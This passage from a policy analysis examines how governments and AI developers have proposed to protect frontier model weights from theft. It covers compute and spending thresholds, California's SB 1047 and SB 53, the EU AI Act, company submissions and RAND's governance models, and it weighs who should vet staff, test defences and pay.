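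This defence doesn't work for small models that are at the frontier. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly too small to reach 10²⁶ operations. Much of the improvement came from further training and from giving the model more time to think, and a limit on training operations doesn't count the thinking. Spies would have good reason to want such a model's weights, which are also quicker to copy than a larger model's.

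Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate artificial training data, to repeat part of a run that failed, or to try a technique that didn't help. Each question has a workable answer, but states might choose different answers, and a developer near the threshold could arrange its work to stay below it.

### Late discovery and early theft

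A capability threshold avoids those counting problems, but it works only if someone finds the dangerous ability. Users of early language models found that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Retraining a model on specialised data, or connecting it to a search engine, can also bring out abilities that its developer never saw. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested repeating a light risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, for as long as a model is in use.

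Repeated assessment works better for controlling access than for preventing theft. A developer that discovers in June that its model can help design a pathogen can restrict the service that day, but tightening security won't help if a spy copied the weights in April. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that people may not know how much it mattered to contain a model until someone has already released, reproduced or stolen it.

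Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability threshold gives developers a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring expensive duties. This is a problem because the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about these models. A regulator could require the tests whatever the results, but it would then need to use something other than the results to decide who must run them.

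A thief can also steal the weights before testing is complete. In the 290-day training run above, a developer that tests only at the end won't yet know what a checkpoint stolen on day 260 can do. Alstott's assessments during training would shorten that delay, but they wouldn't give the developer time to build better defences. RAND found that some measures at its higher security levels take years to put in place, so a company at the second level couldn't reach the fourth quickly enough once a test showed that its model needed it. The company could stop the run and delete the weights, but few would do so willingly.

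The case for compute thresholds is stronger for security rules than for release rules. Officials can wait for test results before deciding whether to restrict a model's release, but security has to be in place before training starts, when only the plan and the budget are available. Test results can still help officials decide which models need more than the basic level of protection. Anderljung and colleagues also recommended that developers use trials on smaller models to forecast abilities, though forecasts of particular abilities were unreliable when they wrote.

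### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for a different trigger in a paper published on 7 July 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Ball wrote it before joining the White House science office. They proposed that a law cover any company that spends more than a set amount on advanced AI research, regardless of the characteristics of its models. Their sample wording set the threshold at $1 billion, spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They thought five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems.

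Some policy researchers compared banks with drug companies. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a pill doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as a whole, because a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Protecting weights is much more like supervising a bank, because a file that was safe one day can be exposed the next if an administrator changes a setting or a supplier installs a faulty update.

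Security duties also make more sense for a company than for a particular model, because a developer vets staff, guards buildings and watches its network for all its projects at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that a rule about particular models would miss a developer that failed to vet new employees or let a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm. Such a rule would also cause arguments over when a changed model counts as a new one. They deliberately left open what the law should require, and described a range from publishing basic information to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants.

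A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

The exclusion of smaller companies is a more serious gap. At the cost assumed earlier, a start-up could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ operations for about $420 million and remain well below $1 billion. If its model were close to the frontier and its security weak, a thief who found the largest companies too difficult would naturally target it instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that their approach might cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to many developers.

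A spending trigger can also miss organisations that hold weights without developing them. Mistral's 2024 leak, for example, came from a customer's employee. Alstott's proposal came closer to covering such cases because it applied to operators of large clusters as well as to model developers. A law could combine the approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, as a possible intermediate step, covering any developer that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ operations and then regulating all its risky activities. That would protect the company's smaller but valuable models too.

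### Who would enforce the rule, and with what penalty?

Fist and colleagues wanted Congress to create one regulator for frontier AI, because separate agencies for health, finance and defence would all examine the same general-purpose models. Other agencies would support it. For example, NIST would contribute standards, and the intelligence agencies could judge whether releasing a model would help a rival state.

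Anderljung and colleagues took most of their proposed penalties from financial regulation. An authority could name developers that broke the rules, fine them, withdraw their licences or exclude them from the market. It would need powers to demand information and inspect sites, because otherwise it could punish only the failures that became public. Security rules depend especially on inspection because a developer may not know that someone has stolen its weights.

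A fine has to be large to change a developer's decision. Suppose a company saves $20 million by not building an isolated network, and inspectors would notice half the time. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to make building the network cheaper. A refused licence can cost a company more than a fine, because it delays the next model. The developer could use its chips for something else in the meantime, but it would still fall behind its rivals.

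Licensing has its own drawbacks. Officials would have to judge a developer's defences in advance, and a regulator short of expertise may come to rely on the companies it supervises. Anderljung and colleagues also worried that licences would concentrate power in licensed firms, that governments might abuse the power to refuse a licence, and that developers might move abroad. They suggested subsidies to help smaller companies comply.

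### California's SB 1047

California came closest to making these ideas law with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added the cost threshold because critics had warned that cheaper computing would bring ordinary models above the operations threshold. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million.

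The bill also required developers to have reasonable technical, physical and administrative protections against unauthorised access before they started training a covered model. These had to suit the risks, including those from sophisticated attackers. The state attorney general would enforce the law in court. If a violation led to physical harm, theft of property or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or 30 per cent for later violations.

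The bill would have covered a developer planning a $167 million training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations from the first day, so its defences would have had to be ready before the weights existed. If a foreign service had stolen the weights on day 200, the attorney general would have had to show that the protections were not reasonable, perhaps by comparing them with RAND's security levels. Copying the weights would arguably have counted as theft of property, with a penalty of up to about $17 million. The bill would have placed no duty on a developer that trained a strong reasoning model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

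The word "reasonable" is flexible enough to cover new forms of attack. But it leaves a developer unsure whether RAND's third security level is enough or the fourth is required, and a court would settle the question only after something had gone wrong. An inspector could settle it earlier by applying a detailed standard, but no one had written one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The first objection was less persuasive against the security duty, since thieves have most to gain from expensive models. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which they delivered in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

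### What later law requires

In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection.

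The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It presumes that a model is in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act would therefore cover the 400-billion-parameter model that Alstott's rule leaves out. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

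SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. RAND recommended a security team of about 100 people for its fourth security level, which would cost $30 million a year at an assumed $300,000 per person. A developer in California can avoid that expense without risking the fine by committing to less security in its published framework and then keeping that commitment.

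## What did the developers themselves ask for?

Among the companies that these laws would bind, Anthropic asked government for the most on security in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI supported licences that might include security conditions, and Google wanted shared standards. Meta mainly asked officials not to restrict open release. The companies also wrote at length about their own defences, but these descriptions were not requests to government.

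### Anthropic's two statements of 25 July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Anthropic and six other companies promised the White House that they would guard weights as carefully as their most valuable trade secrets. Four days later, in the post that recommended two-party control, Anthropic called for a much higher standard, with frontier models and the research behind them secured to levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies", because it said future models could upset economic and security affairs within and between countries.

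Anthropic wanted NIST to extend its software security framework, the SSDF, to model development, which NIST did a year later. It also wanted officials to work with developers as they do with companies in critical infrastructure sectors such as financial services. It suggested that government could do this by making frontier AI a special part of the existing information technology sector. Government would then not have needed to set up a new sector, and developers and agencies would have had a way to exchange information about attackers.

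Anthropic was vague about when voluntary measures should become compulsory. It wrote in its summary that many measures could begin voluntarily, and that "in time" government might use its purchasing or regulatory powers to require them. Later in the document, it suggested putting two-party control and secure development into federal contracts in the near term. It did not say what should prompt regulation after that, such as a theft, a new model ability or slow progress by other companies.

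On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was firmer. He told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that frontier developers, including Anthropic, "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" when they stored their systems (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said Anthropic had already shared its views on good security practice with the government and other developers.

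This was part of Amodei's first recommendation, to secure the AI supply chain. The chain he described ran from chipmaking machines to chips to the trained models on companies' servers, and he described cybertheft as a kind of export. Controls on chip exports achieve much less if a rival can copy the model trained on those chips. When a senator asked about limiting components made in China, Amodei suggested also considering whether American products were ending up in the wrong places.

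Amodei also gave a reason for security that the think tanks had mostly left out. He wanted new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, and accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He argued that keeping the technology away from rivals would give the country "enough breathing room" to be strict with its own companies. If American developers are 18 months ahead and mandatory testing delays them by six months, they still lead by a year. But if a rival steals their newest weights, the lead disappears, and the same six months of testing could put them behind.

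Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone cause harm with biology. It found that existing models could supply some of the hard steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that models might supply all of them within two or three years, and he based the urgency of his request on this forecast. He gave the findings only in outline and offered senators private briefings, which was reasonable given the subject but left outsiders unable to check the findings. He also said a malicious group might get such a model by building it, stealing it, or adapting a published one. The standards he wanted for stored models would address only theft.

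### OpenAI's licence proposal

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified before the same subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards.

OpenAI added security to the idea of licensing on 12 June, in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). It suggested that government could require a licence to create any model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt "state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards". A licence that covers development, as this one would, can help to prevent theft.

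OpenAI also thought that licensing companies that supply computing power could be a powerful way to enforce the rules. Ten days later, Altman (2023) gave senators nearly the same passage on licences in *Questions for the Record*, but left out the idea of licensing computing suppliers and added that small firms should not face undue burdens.

Neither document mentions the theft of models. Apart from the phrase about safeguards, OpenAI's main security concern was protecting the information that companies would have to disclose to a regulator. This is sensible, since a spy could use a government register of large training runs to find targets. But OpenAI did not define "state-of-the-art" security or say who would judge it.

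Altman came closer to the researchers' argument when a senator asked him about liability. He wrote that if the rules were too lax, a company might benefit "at the expense of the overall good of society". The same gap between private and public interest makes developers likely to spend too little on security. But Altman was discussing harm from products in use, not from stolen weights.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2024

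In early 2024, NTIA invited comments on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights (NTIA, 2024). The request concerned deliberate release, so companies had no need to discuss theft, and OpenAI did not ask for help preventing it. OpenAI (2024) wanted government to bring together experts in AI, critical infrastructure and offensive hacking to agree on the most important cyber threats from AI, and to build realistic environments for testing models against them. It also wanted policy to stay flexible because the evidence changed every few months.

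One of OpenAI's examples is nevertheless a good argument for protecting weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had found and disrupted hackers working for foreign states who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. OpenAI pointed out that it couldn't have done so if it had published the weights. The same would be true if the hackers had stolen them.

On 3 May 2024, OpenAI explained in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* why weights are harder to protect from theft than some other digital valuables. A cryptocurrency owner can keep wallet keys on a device that never touches the internet, but a developer has to put its weights on computers that customers can reach and on research machines where staff train new models. The weights must also be decrypted before they can run, so encrypting the stored file is not enough.

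OpenAI proposed six measures:

- AI chips that can prove they are genuine, and that keep the weights encrypted until the chip loads them
- Isolation from untrusted networks and from other customers of the same cloud company
- Stronger physical security at data centres, with research into remote switches that cut off a site or wipe its data
- Security audits designed for AI
- AI tools to help defenders
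- Continuing research into ways round the other measures

Chipmakers, cloud companies and auditors would have to do much of the work OpenAI proposed. For example, OpenAI wanted protection against a cloud company's own engineers and spies who had stolen or bought those engineers' access. It promised to collaborate with government but named no agency and asked for no law or public money. It acknowledged that the measures would need investment, and invited researchers to apply for its own cybersecurity grants.

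A month later, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI described how it protected its research supercomputers. Both posts are evidence of what a large developer thought it needed, but the May post gave officials little to act on beyond supporting better standards and research.

### Google and Microsoft

Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models and keeps its more capable Gemini models private. In its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), Google told NTIA that it expected "increased attempts to disrupt, degrade, deceive, and steal" frontier models as they became more powerful. It argued that even careful open release depends on good security, because testing a model first or releasing it in stages to trusted users doesn't help if someone leaks the weights beforehand.

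Google then said that it keeps its models on its own infrastructure, under central security teams, and has published general advice called the Secure AI Framework. It was also preparing stricter rules for its frontier models. Staff would assign each model a risk category based on its expected performance and monitor the model during training. An expert committee would decide when to change a category or relax the safeguards. Google said it would apply each category's safeguards after training, although it argued in the same passage that protection had to start at the beginning of development.

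Google's requests were mostly about standards. It wanted NTIA to urge developers to protect their weights, promote security frameworks that government and companies could share, and encourage use of the SSDF. It also wanted SLSA, a scheme for tracing where software came from, promoted as a national standard. Google said government should first identify which AI abilities would be dangerous in fields such as biological and nuclear weapons. Officials and developers could then agree on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one would need more testing or stronger cybersecurity. Google warned the Commerce Department against restricting releases before these thresholds were precisely defined.

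Google also made a request about liability that could weaken security. It wanted responsibility for harm to fall on whoever was closest to the product's final use, especially with open models, because a developer can't see what people do with them. If a model were stolen, this rule would put the blame on the thief, whom American courts probably couldn't reach. The developer would then have no legal reason to count the public's losses when deciding how much to spend on security. Google did not discuss this case. It did want upstream developers to follow good safety practice, so a law could follow its advice on ordinary misuse and still hold developers responsible for storing model weights carelessly.

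Microsoft had supported binding rules earlier. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published on 25 May 2023, it proposed a new agency to license the most capable models and the operators of the data centres used for them. Operators would have to meet conditions including cybersecurity and physical security. Microsoft would have needed a licence itself, since it ran many such data centres and supplied OpenAI's computers. Its plan was close to the one OpenAI mentioned in June and, like a development licence, could cover unreleased weights.

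### Meta and open weights

Meta's requests were about keeping open release legal and respected, and none concerned theft. Meta (2024) asked NTIA to emphasise the national importance of open models and to support common standards for measuring risk. It also wanted American leadership in international agreements and a federal law to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

Meta argued that closed models "create an illusion of security" because they can leak or be stolen, and only the developer then knows enough to limit the damage. With an open model, it said, thousands of outsiders look for faults. The best-known leak was of Meta's own LLaMA. The risk of theft is as good a reason to make theft harder as it is to avoid depending on secrecy alone.

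Meta also had weights to protect. It had withheld its Audiobox speech model from all but a small group of researchers, partly because people might use it to impersonate others, and it had not released a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It added that a developer might keep a model private for business reasons, given estimates that training would soon cost more than $1 billion. Even a company that intends to publish a model has to guard the weights until it has finished testing and decided whether to release them.

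### What the companies left out

The companies differed more in what they asked for than in how many requests they made. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, an informal comparison by Wei, Moulange and colleagues based on nine hours of work, records that Anthropic wanted clearer antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety.

| Kind of request, 2023–2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
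|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Exchange between developers and agencies, as in critical infrastructure | Expert agreement on the main cyber threats from AI | Joint work on which abilities are dangerous |
| Standards | The SSDF extended to models, and two-party control | Tests for dangerous abilities, and security audits for AI | The SSDF, and SLSA as a national standard |
| Money | For NIST and research on measuring risk | None for protecting weights | For research on testing and open models |
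| Legal protection | Clearer antitrust law | Liability shared between developers, customers and users | Liability closest to the final use |
| Binding rules | Security standards for stored models, with contract terms as an early step | Licences that could include security | Possibly, stronger security above a capability threshold |

None of the three developers asked agencies to vet its researchers or test its defences by attacking them. Nor did any ask for public money to secure its own weights, although developers could not buy some of the equipment they would need. Amodei did ask for funding, but to measure what models can do.

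The developers also avoided the details that would have made a security rule enforceable. None said which class of attacker a developer should have to stop, which is understandable because most of these documents came before RAND's final scale. But the companies didn't need a scale to propose a fine for weak security or a duty to tell government about a theft. The closest any of them came to proposing a penalty was Altman's suggestion that an agency could withdraw a licence. A duty to report would have been awkward for OpenAI, which had kept its 2023 breach from the authorities.

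### Requests since 2025

The companies' positions diverged after the change of president. In March 2025 submissions to the White House on its AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels for sharing threats with intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and a new generation of security standards for AI computing. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give companies relief from state AI laws.

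Two months later, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that this contradicted Altman's 2023 testimony. The setting had changed too. The witnesses beside Altman included the heads of AMD, which makes AI chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, according to the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*. Tech Policy Press recorded a senator's complaint that President Biden's export rule on chips and model weights would have crippled American companies' sales abroad.

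That September, OpenAI (2025) published a plan for American AI infrastructure, warning of an "Electron Gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. In a separate letter on computing, it argued that American cyber defence needed both the strongest defensive models and secure computers to run them on. OpenAI had framed security differently in 2023, as a condition that government might impose on developers.

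Anthropic became more specific and more willing to accept legal requirements. In a June 2026 policy framework, it proposed a federal law requiring large developers to maintain a security programme covering weights, training computers, internal processes and partners' access (Anthropic, 2026). The programme would have to withstand attacks by outsiders and insiders, and be stronger where a theft would do more harm. Developers would describe it publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request.

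The framework also filled several of the gaps in the 2023 requests:

- A developer would have to report the theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it or having good reason to believe it had happened.
- It would have to test its defences regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weakness it found and how far it had got with repairs.
- Government agencies would try running some of these tests themselves, or jointly with developers, as the field matured.
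- Outside evaluators with special access to models would need security that matched the sensitivity of that access.
- Developers would get legal protection for sharing threat intelligence and defences against distillation with each other and with government.

The penalties are less complete because they don't cover weak security. Anthropic would let the agency seek fines from a developer that failed to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, and the fines would rise with the company's worldwide revenue. If a spy steals the weights from a developer that accurately described its poor defences and reports the theft on day 14, that developer may owe nothing under these provisions, while a company with better defences that reports on day 20 could face a fine. To close this gap, Congress would have to add a penalty for weak defences and a minimum standard for judging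 them.

### Would security rules protect the largest companies from competition?

Critics of AI regulation suspect that leading developers ask for rules to burden their rivals. Security does take up a larger share of a small company's budget. The 100-person team that RAND recommended for its fourth security level might cost $30 million a year, which is 30 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $100 million a year and 0.6 per cent for one that spends $5 billion.

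Some of the requests also suited the companies that made them. Google had used an internal version of SLSA for about a decade before it asked NTIA to promote the scheme nationally, so it would have had little to change. It did say volunteers who maintain open-source software should not have to bear the cost. Anthropic was already introducing two-party control when it recommended it to government. A small developer could meet many security rules most cheaply by renting from a large cloud company, which would bring business to Google and Microsoft. When Amodei testified, senators raised the role of large technology companies in smaller AI firms, among other subjects, according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

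These requests would bind the companies making them. Amodei named Anthropic among the companies that should have to comply, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the scale of its computing was a promising basis for imposing extra duties on "actors like us". But a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more, so whom the rule exempts matters more than whether it binds the company that asked for it.

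Anthropic's 2026 framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so a start-up with a $100 million budget would have no new duties. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI wanted catastrophic risk assessments only from developers whose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, arguing that the tests could use up much of a small project's budget. Thresholds like these largely address the complaint about cost, and fines that rise with revenue fall hardest on the biggest companies.

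Companies' responses to a likely law are better evidence of what they wanted than their general statements. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed a security duty on the largest developers, and argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and obtained some, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Because the bill set a $100 million cost threshold, OpenAI would have had good reason to accept it as a way to keep rivals out only if it expected smaller companies to grow into that threshold. Its opposition, like Altman's change of mind on licensing in 2025, suggests that it cared more about its own burden than about excluding rivals.

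The suspicion is more plausible for open models. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told NTIA that restricting them would slow innovation and reduce competition. Google thought some future models should carry a strong presumption against open release. If that became law, it would limit Meta's way of competing much more than Google's own. The dispute was still going in 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a surprisingly strong model. Amodei then denied that Anthropic wanted a ban on open-weight models (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic’s Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing*).

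A duty to guard private weights doesn't stop anyone from publishing theirs, so this objection applies to it much less than to a limit on release or a licence that an agency can refuse. Officials could reduce the remaining advantage to large companies by accepting any method that gives equal protection, instead of requiring a scheme that one developer already uses. But exempting small companies, as Anthropic's thresholds do, leaves the same security gap as Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger.

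## How did the proposals divide the work between government and developers?

By the end of 2024, most of these researchers and companies thought government should be able to make developers protect their weights, at least in some circumstances. They agreed much less on who should vet staff, test defences and pay.

In the table, "testing" means attacking a developer's defences, not checking what a model will do. "Shared" means government and developers would each do part of the job. "Unclear" means a broad duty might include the job without specifying who would do it. A year in brackets marks an entry from after 2024.

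| Source and dates | Intelligence | Vetting | Testing | Standards | Compulsion | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, May 2024 | Not addressed | Developer; shared from SL4 | Developer | Developer, using RAND's levels | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Alstott, September 2023 | Shared | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Government | Not addressed |
| CNAS, July 2023 to June 2026 | Shared (2026) | Government, for a few security staff (2026) | Government, for chips only | Government | Government | Shared, for hardware research |
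| CSET, 2025 | Shared (2025) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Shared (2025) | Government, for disclosure only (2025) | Government, for research (2025) |
| IFP, June 2024 to 2025 | Government (2025) | Shared (2025) | Government (2025) | Government | Government, as a condition of permits | Shared (2025) |
| Gladstone, February 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Government | Government | Unclear |
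| Anthropic, July 2023 to June 2026 | Shared | Developer | Shared (2026) | Government | Government | Not addressed |
| OpenAI, June 2023 to May 2024 | Not addressed | Developer | Developer, with outside auditors | Unclear | Government | Developer, for research |

Before 2025, six of the eight proposed some government power to compel developers, though OpenAI and IFP only raised the possibility. None asked a federal agency to test a developer's whole defences by attacking them until 2025, so requests for practical help came later than proposals for compulsion. Few discussed funding, which in effect leaves developers to pay for the guards and equipment.

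### Information, control, loss and legal power

The researchers seldom stated a general rule for dividing the work. CSET came closest when it argued that government should not burden companies with responsibilities that government is better suited to carry. Across the proposals, the division of tasks depends on four considerations: who has the information, who controls the systems, who bears the loss, and who can compel others to act.

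Agencies know more about foreign spies and developers know more about their own networks, which is a reason for them to share the work. But most of the proposals leave daily security with the developer, and there is a good reason to do so. A developer can close an employee's account in minutes, whereas an outside agency would need the developer's cooperation or a legal order.

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied seven American security regimes in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* and found that each was shaped by who would bear the loss from a security failure. In electricity and card payments, one careless firm could harm all the others, so the firms first organised their own rules. Government set the rules for high-risk chemical plants, where the likely victims are outsiders. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such a plant. Where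 government's own secrets were at risk, officials made security a condition of contracts.

Theft of weights could fit any of these descriptions. An industry body might be enough if the main victims are other developers. If the main victims are the public, the developer has too little incentive to protect the weights, and someone else has to set the minimum level of security.

Only government can impose fines, search intelligence records or make arrests. In the electricity industry, some companies did not fully follow voluntary rules, so the industry's own standards body asked for stronger legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005.

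The developer controls the systems but may bear only a small part of the loss if the model weights are stolen. Giving control to government would address that mismatch, but it would also take decisions away from the engineers who understand the systems best.

Legal power can also discourage disclosure, because a company will tell an adviser about its weaknesses more readily than it will tell an agency that can fine it. Mitch and colleagues noted that developers may refuse government testers for fear of attracting more scrutiny, yet the testers in their own proposed mandatory regime report to the regulator. Congress could reduce the problem by barring fines for weaknesses that a developer reports and repairs promptly.

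Legal power does not guarantee expertise either. One independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Industry rules can also fall short. A review of the electricity standards found that they left out some recognised good practice.

### RAND's four models of 2025

In 2024, RAND called for others to define each actor's role. Mitch and colleagues took up that task by designing three regimes with common security rules, plus a fourth arrangement that relies on voluntary cooperation. They meant the designs as examples to adapt.

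Under mandatory standards, Congress would turn CAISI, the Commerce Department body that works with AI companies, into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee its main decisions. Developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations would submit a security plan and face regular inspections, and testers from the NSA or CISA could attack their systems. Those using between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations would undergo yearly audits. Smaller developers would register their models and certify their own compliance. All three groups would have to report significant security incidents within 72 hours.

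Mitch and colleagues proposed that a developer that failed an inspection should first get time to make repairs, for example 30 days for a critical weakness. If it did not make them, fines would start at $100,000 and rise to $10 million for the worst failures, plus perhaps $5 million a day. Total fines would be capped at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. A developer with annual revenue of $1 billion that was fined at the highest rates would reach its $20 million cap after two days. The regulator would then have to rely on its power to halt training or release.

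The design's example baseline would be hard for small developers to meet. It applies even to models below 10²³ operations and roughly matches RAND's third security level (SL3), which calls for a security team of at least two dozen people. A university group could hardly comply, so Congress would have to exempt small models or write a lighter baseline for them.

FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, would also approve AI developers for federal use. An accredited outside assessor would test the developer's security, and FedRAMP would grant approval for a set period, such as two years. The required security level would depend on the data an agency gave the model: up to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data, and SL5 for secret and top secret material.

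This approach addresses a gap in current federal purchasing. Agencies can already use leading AI models through approved cloud services, but developers don't have to apply the full set of federal controls to the systems on which they build those models. Mitch and colleagues proposed closing the gap by extending the 2022 White House memorandum behind the software attestation rule. The budget director withdrew that rule in January 2026, so officials would now need a different basis for the proposal.

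Under industry certification, leading developers and security experts would form a consortium to write standards, accredit auditors and publish a register of certified models. Government officials could attend but not vote. Developers would join voluntarily but then have to accept the consortium's findings, and the consortium could publicly withdraw a certificate. It would have few ways to stop a member that objected from leaving. Certificates can also mislead. In the card payment industry, independent tests found that some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so some companies passed despite serious weaknesses.

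Under voluntary cooperation, developers would choose their security measures, and agencies would help with standards, intelligence, testing and vetting. Mitch and colleagues wanted one lead agency to deal with developers, because people they interviewed found the number of federal contacts confusing. Developers could submit staff names for vetting and receive a pass or fail. A similar programme for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links before its legal authority expired in 2023.

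Government testers could also spend longer on a test than commercial ones, whose projects typically last two or three months. CISA once spent about eight months testing a single federal agency. To build trust, Mitch and colleagues suggested starting with exercises in which the developer's defenders work alongside the testers and watch what they do. But CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025, and testers elsewhere in government were already in short supply.

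Mitch and colleagues rated mandatory standards highest for security, compliance and burden on industry. They rated voluntary cooperation lowest for security and compliance, but among the least burdensome. These ratings are informed judgements. The researchers interviewed 17 people, relatively few of them current employees of AI developers, and there was too little public data to show which of the seven existing regimes had produced the best security.

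The examples also complicate the ranking, because the standards in the mandatory model stop at about SL4, while approval for the most sensitive federal work requires SL5. Mandatory standards would apply to more developers but would not necessarily protect any one developer better.

Government would need enough staff to run whichever approach it chose. The office that enforces federal health privacy rules lost 30 per cent of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023, while reported incidents rose substantially. Delays at FedRAMP led some agencies to use cloud services it had not approved. A regulator for frontier AI would have far fewer companies to inspect, which should help, but its inspectors would need much rarer skills.

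Mitch and colleagues advised officials to choose a model for dividing the work based on how dangerous they think frontier AI could become and how much they trust market incentives.

### A voluntary division in 2026

*After Mythos*, a 2026 playbook for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), resembles RAND's voluntary approach but gives agencies more specific tasks. Rosen and Covino wrote it after Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Mythos Preview, had hacking abilities that the company judged too dangerous for public release.

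Under these proposals, the White House would coordinate the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to speed up the writing of standards for high-security data centres. The same agencies would work with industry on a small pilot facility to find out whether advanced protections are practical and what they cost. The NSA would extend its industry partnerships to developers and the data centres that hold frontier weights.

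The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, would combine classified intelligence with what CAISI learns from companies and outside evaluators, then send warnings to federal agencies and industry. This follows the principle that whoever has the information should supply it. However, developers would have to deal with several agencies, whereas Mitch and colleagues wanted them to have one main contact.

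The playbook asks more of government than most of the 2023 proposals did. Rosen and Covino wanted Congress to give CAISI a basis in law and at least $84 million a year, though that money would pay for much besides security. But developers could still decline the NSA's help, so one with poor defences could carry on much as before. They suggested that government might require accredited outside audits for regulation or purchasing, but they did not make accepting help with weight security a condition of either.

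### The case for government-run security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted government to do much more. On 4 June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive as soon as 2027. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that rival states would then make stealing AGI their top priority.

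Aschenbrenner thought companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage if they adopted practices like those of trading firms, which keep valuable methods secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour. But he wrote that security against a state's full effort "will only be possible with government help".

He argued this because government has powers and knowledge that companies lack. It can vet employees intensively and threaten people with prison for leaking secrets. It also knows how to protect military sites, and the NSA understands state attackers far better than any company does. He wanted isolated data centres guarded like military bases, security clearances for researchers, and continual test attacks by the NSA or a similar body. These protections would have to cover the computers that serve the model as well as those that train it, because both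 hold the weights.

Aschenbrenner also answered the complaint that security slows research. He argued that a developer that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown may fall behind its American rivals, so each has a reason to refuse. If all of them accept it, none falls behind the others, and the country keeps 90 per cent of its pace while protecting the results. This is a strong argument for rules that bind every developer, but it doesn't show that government has to run the security itself.

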